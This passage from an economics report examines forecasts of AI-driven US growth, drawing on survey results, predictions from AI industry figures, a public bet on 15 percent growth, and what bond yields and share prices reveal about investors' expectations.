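The lag in interest rates helps only for a while. With growth of 10 percent in the second column, debt falls to 89 percent of GDP after about five years and then rises again as the old debt comes due. With growth of 20 percent, real interest payments reach about 12 percent of GDP in the tenth year, or two thirds of federal revenue. The government would then be vulnerable to any slowdown, because growth could stop suddenly while it still owed high interest on bonds it had already sold.

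Very fast growth makes any fixed benefit much easier to afford. Paying every American $3,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion, or more than 3 percent of today's GDP. After ten years of growth at 10 percent a year, it would cost little more than 1 percent of GDP. The cost of a $12,000 payment would fall from about 14 percent of GDP to 5 percent. But people who had lost their wages while the economy more than doubled would probably demand more than a fixed payment, and the cost of a benefit that rose with GDP would not fall as a share of it.

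Current law would also produce results that Congress would be unlikely to accept. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with growth of about 18 percent, wages fall by around 85 percent. Payroll taxes, about a third of federal revenue, would fall with them. Although the country could afford to raise Social Security pensions, new ones would eventually shrink because the law links them to average wages.

Much of this would depend on how governments taxed capital. Raising the tax rate on the extra capital income from 15 to about 21 percent would restore all the revenue lost in the table's third column. At 10 percent growth, debt after ten years would then be 95 percent of GDP instead of 111. A country might find it hard to raise this tax alone, because companies can move profits and new data centres abroad. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead tax consumption, or buy shares in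 companies so that the public receives part of the profits directly.

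## What forecasters, bettors and financial markets expect

Forecasters and bettors estimate how likely faster growth is, whereas growth models and budget simulations are used to study what it would require or lead to. Interest rates may also reflect investors' expectations of growth. Most professional forecasters expect American growth of 2 to 2.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade. In a detailed survey on AI, the median economist gave about a one-in-ten chance that growth would average 4 percent or more from 2025 to 2029. Some people at AI companies expect growth of 10 percent or more.

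### Forecasts for the next few years

In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters predicted American growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. Large Wall Street banks expect 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, down from 2.6 percent in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The banks expect growth to slow mainly because AI investment will rise more slowly, and JPMorgan's economists describe the economy as relying on a single source of growth.

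The investment boom is continuing. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more on equipment and buildings than in 2026. The increase equals about 1.6 percent of American GDP. If half of it went to American producers within a year, it would add roughly 0.8 percentage points to growth, so a forecast of about 2 percent growth implies little more than one point from the rest of the economy. In a late November 2026 survey of macroeconomists summarised in the same blog post, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later. Respondents thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause.

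A few people expect much higher growth. Elon Musk wrote in September 2026 that AI could raise American growth to 4 percent in 2027, from 2 percent without it. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) compares this with the Federal Reserve's median forecast of 2.4 percent. In May, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had predicted 5 percent for the same year. Chinn (2026) points out in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that by August GDP was following the average forecast from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. Both predictions cover a single year, and the United States has had years of 4 percent growth without sustaining it.

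The economist Gad Levanon forecasts growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). A recession in one of those years could lower the average by half a point or more.

In the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (September 2026), chief economists ranked Europe last among the world's regions for expected growth, despite a modest improvement.

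### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how AI would affect American growth. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public.

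Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists they had tried to recruit, and about a third were from North America. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little. Karger and colleagues could not correct for differences in opinions about AI, and economists willing to spend a working day on the survey may not be typical.

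Everyone received three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
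- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance of being the closest match, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The 14 percent includes outcomes that fall some way short of the rapid description but still resemble it more than the other two.

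The table shows median forecasts for average annual growth over five years. The forecasts in the first two columns of figures allow for all the ways AI might develop, and those in the last two assume rapid AI progress.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
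| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

So most of these economists would not expect sustained growth of 4 percent even if they were certain of rapid progress. The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are a weak test of this, because that period ends a year before AI has to reach the abilities described. If growth averages about 2.3 percent in 2025 and 2026, it must also average about 4 percent from 2027 to 2029 for the five-year average to reach 3.3 percent.

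The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a better guide to the lasting effect. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives an 80 percent chance that growth in those years will be between 1 and 7 percent a year. For AI experts, the range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Growth of 4 to 5 percent is well inside both ranges, while 10 percent is above both.

Without assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2025–2029 will exceed 4.0 percent. Combining all the economists' forecasts into one distribution puts the chance of reaching 4 percent closer to one in six, because a few economists expect much faster growth than the rest.

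### Why economists expect so little from rapid progress

This is partly because fewer people would work. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, which would be enough for 4 percent GDP growth if the workforce were stable. But economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and they attribute around half of this decline to AI.

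Economists also think adoption will be slow. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that people will use generative AI for only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, rising to 62 percent in 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists their reasons. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing, trade wars and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth and doubted that one could.

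Most of the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some questioned whether GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

Past growth rates may have influenced the forecasts too strongly. The survey software displayed them next to each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts close to past rates. Past growth is normally an excellent guide to future growth, but it is a poor one if machines can do most work, which has never happened.

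### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth, which range from almost no effect to 30 percent a year. He concluded that optimists and sceptics would make similar forecasts if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this and found that forecasters disagree more about how AI will affect the economy than about what it will be able to do.

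Variance measures how widely forecasts are spread. About 84 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 comes from individual economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Another 16 percent comes from economists predicting different growth rates for the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent comes from differences over which scenario is likely. Disagreement about economics therefore contributes roughly fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI.

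A rough calculation shows why. A quarter of the economists give rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. Since rapid progress adds about one percentage point to expected growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises an economist's overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. The middle half of the overall forecasts runs from 2 to 3 percent, a much larger difference.

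But the method can miss disagreement about AI. Someone who imagines AI slightly better than a human professional and someone who imagines millions of superhuman researchers would both choose the rapid scenario. If they predicted different growth rates, the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also combine office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues think such misunderstandings were limited, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than described.

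Cunningham also compared different groups of people. His collection includes AI company leaders, who imagine far more capable machines than most economists do. Few survey respondents held such views, so each conclusion may be right for the group it covers.

A later result supports Karger and colleagues, at least for people like those they surveyed. In February 2026, a separate expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the earlier respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Better AI alone may not change many economists' minds about growth until its effects appear in economic data.

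### More recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about growth again in June and July 2026, this time for all advanced economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance that growth that year would be at least 10 percent. In developing countries, rapid progress hardly changes the expected rate of about 6 percent. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

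This is one of the few expert forecasts of 4 to 5 percent growth that includes Europe. But it depends on rapid AI progress by 2030, and it is for 2050, which is too late to help with debts that are rising now.

When the institute asked a broader question in the autumn, about 80 percent of each group thought that little about the world would look different by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Respondents did not forecast GDP, and growth of 4 percent would be compatible with either answer. After four years, an economy growing at that rate would be only about 8 percent larger than one growing at 2 percent, a difference most people would barely notice.

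Many of these groups have been too cautious about AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Advances that leaders expected within six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months. This is a reason to give rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance, but not to trust company leaders equally on growth, which also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how much they invest.

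### Predictions from people in the AI industry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay in which he set out much of his reasoning, describes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects such AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He accepts that the time experiments take, regulation and people's reluctance to change would slow progress.

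Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". In his account, AI first automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. It then solves the remaining problems in robotics, and robots build factories that produce more robots. His prediction depends on fully automated AI research and cheap robots for most physical work, neither of which exists yet.

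Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, a prospect he called outlandish. His figure nearly matches the $44.4 trillion in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). If he was using the same definitions, his figure implies average growth of about 10 percent a year from mid-2026. Anthropic gives no probability for the extreme scenario, so the figure is more a possibility than a forecast.

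Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed it. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year. It could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of about 15 percent a year.

All these people have a financial interest in high expectations, because investors pay more for AI companies if they think AI will transform the economy. They also know more than outsiders about what the next models can do. Moll and Imas think the main problem is that people in the industry extrapolate from their surroundings. Someone who has watched AI take over most of the programming at one company may expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. Moll and Imas also suggest that some people may have found growth theory too convincing because its mathematics is elegant.

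Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth for the next 10 to 15 years is still about twice what most forecasters expect. They don't present it as a forecast or derive it from a model, so it is stronger evidence against growth of 10 percent than it is for growth of 4 or 5 percent.

The table lists these figures alongside the survey results. The expert panel's figures and Moll and Imas's are for advanced economies, Aschenbrenner does not name a country, and the rest are for the United States.

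| Who | Date | Growth (percent a year) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | December 2026 | 1.9–2.5 | 2027 |
| Professional forecasters | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1–2.4 | 2026–2029 |
| Economists, median | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5 | 2025–2029 |
| Gad Levanon | November 2026 | 3–4 without a recession | Until 2031 |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | 4 | 2027 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | September 2026 | 4–5 | Next 10–15 years |
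| Kevin Hassett | May 2026 | 5 | 2027 |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | June and July 2026 | 5 | 2050 |
| Jack Clark | October 2026 | About 10 | Until 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | 10–15 | Not specified |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 30 or more | Decade ahead |

### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether American real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side. Benjamin Moll, the economist who wrote the essay with Imas, staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them.

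The fast-growth side wins if GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. Nobody pays anything until the bet is settled, and the stakes rise with consumer prices.

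At odds of four to one, someone who stakes $1 on fast growth to win $4 breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent, because one win then offsets four losses. The person betting on fast growth should therefore believe the chance is above 20 percent, and the person betting against it should believe the chance is below 20 percent, but the odds don't show how far above or below.

People who would keep their winnings may need to see a higher chance of fast growth before betting on it, because they would win only when they would probably be richer anyway. If a dollar is worth 30 percent more to them when growth is slow, the break-even chance rises to about 25 percent. This may not apply to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

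The fast-growth side would win the bet under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 16.6 percent in the year to January 2030. It would lose if growth were 5 percent a year, or even 12. Moll's willingness to bet $40,000 is therefore consistent with his baseline of 4 to 5 percent, and the bet provides no evidence for or against growth at that rate. It also reflects the views of only five people, who follow each other's arguments online.

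### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates.

Chow and colleagues start from the standard growth model, in which people who expect to be much richer save less and so push up interest rates. They add that people who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth or extinction, while low rates suggest that they expect neither. They found that countries with higher long-term real rates had tended to grow faster afterwards, and concluded that investors at the time did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

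The size of the effect depends on how likely investors think fast growth is. Suppose growth will otherwise be 2 percent a year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich (θ = 1 in the formula for interest rates). An inflation-protected bond that pays $1 in ten years is then worth

price = *p* × (1 + g)^(−10) + (1 − *p*) × 1.02^(−10),

where *p* is the chance of fast growth and g is the fast growth rate. This leaves out impatience, which raises the yield by about the same amount in every case. The table shows how much the bond's annual yield would rise, in percentage points.

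| Possible growth over ten years (percent a year) | 10 percent chance | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 18 |

Yields rise by less than expected growth does because the bond is most valuable to people if growth turns out slow. A 20 percent chance of 10 percent growth raises expected growth by 1.6 percentage points but the yield by only 1.1. With θ at 2, the yield would rise by 1.8 points.

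Real yields show that investors don't confidently expect growth of 10 to 20 percent over the next ten years. Based on CBO's forecasts, the real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds is a little over 2 percent. If investors were certain of 10 percent growth, it should be several points higher. But investors could still share the surveyed economists' view that there is a one-in-ten chance of growth around 4 or 5 percent. That chance would raise yields by about a quarter of a point, which investors' views on inflation and government borrowing could easily hide.

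### How bond yields have reacted to AI

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected Treasury bonds and company bonds fell on average, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

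In the standard economic model, a fall in yields means that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or near-unlimited plenty, had become less likely. Yields react only to news that differs from what investors already believed. They may therefore fall after an impressive release because investors had expected an even better AI model, even if those investors still expect AI to raise growth.

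The evidence is limited because there were few major releases in those two years, and other news, such as inflation figures and Federal Reserve decisions, affects bond prices over several weeks. The releases also predate the agents and scientific results of 2025 and 2026, so investors may react differently now.

The economists Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation, that growth makes government debt safer. A long-term yield includes the interest rates investors expect over the bond's life and compensation for risk. If AI raises future tax revenue, the government is less likely to default or to let inflation reduce the value of its debt, so lenders may accept less compensation. For example, if news about AI raised expected interest rates by 0.1 percentage points but lowered the compensation for risk by 0.2, the yield would fall by 0.1 points even though investors expected faster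 growth.

This argument is stronger for a heavily indebted government. It assumes that faster growth would improve the budget, which depends largely on whether spending grows with the economy. The fall in company bond yields fits the argument, because lenders set those yields partly by comparison with Treasury yields. Comparing countries could test the explanation. If AI news makes government debt safer, yields should fall more in France or the United States than in Germany, which has much less debt.

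More recently, yields have risen across the Group of Seven, but IMF economists list expectations of AI-driven growth as only one of several causes. Monetary policy is part of the upward pressure on American rates. Most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate two or three more times within four months to control inflation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Yields on 20- or 30-year inflation-protected bonds would be a better guide to growth expectations, because current inflation and the next few central bank decisions affect them less.

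### What prices cannot reveal

A yield reflects both how likely investors think fast growth is and how fast it would be. Under the assumptions in the table, a rise of one percentage point could mean that investors see either an 18 percent chance of 10 percent growth for ten years or a 37 percent chance of 5 percent growth. These two beliefs have very different implications for public debt.

It is also hard to infer from bond yields when investors expect a boom to begin. A ten-year yield depends on growth over the whole period, so it would change very little if they expected the boom to start in 2035. Yields also depend on whose income grows. If AI enriched a small group and other people saved more because they feared losing their jobs, real rates could stay low while GDP grew quickly.

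Share prices are no easier to interpret. In a simple formula, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. With a required return of 7 percent and growth of 2 percent, a share is worth 20 times its dividend. If growth rises to 5 percent and the required return rises to 10 percent, it is still worth 20 times its dividend. Faster growth raises share prices only if interest rates rise less than growth does, or if companies keep a larger part of national income.

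High valuations for AI companies may therefore mean that investors expect them to take profits from other firms or income from workers. That can make the AI companies' owners rich without much growth in GDP. According to Econbrowser, technology companies account for between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so the index partly reflects investors' expectations about who will profit from AI.

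Investors can also be wrong. Those convinced that growth will soon reach 10 percent could sell long-term bonds and profit if rates rose, but they might lose money for years first. A small group with better information about AI may not have enough money to move a market as large as that for Treasury bonds. Treasury prices mostly reflect the beliefs of pension funds, banks and foreign governments, many of which hold bonds for safety or because regulations encourage it, whatever they think about AI.
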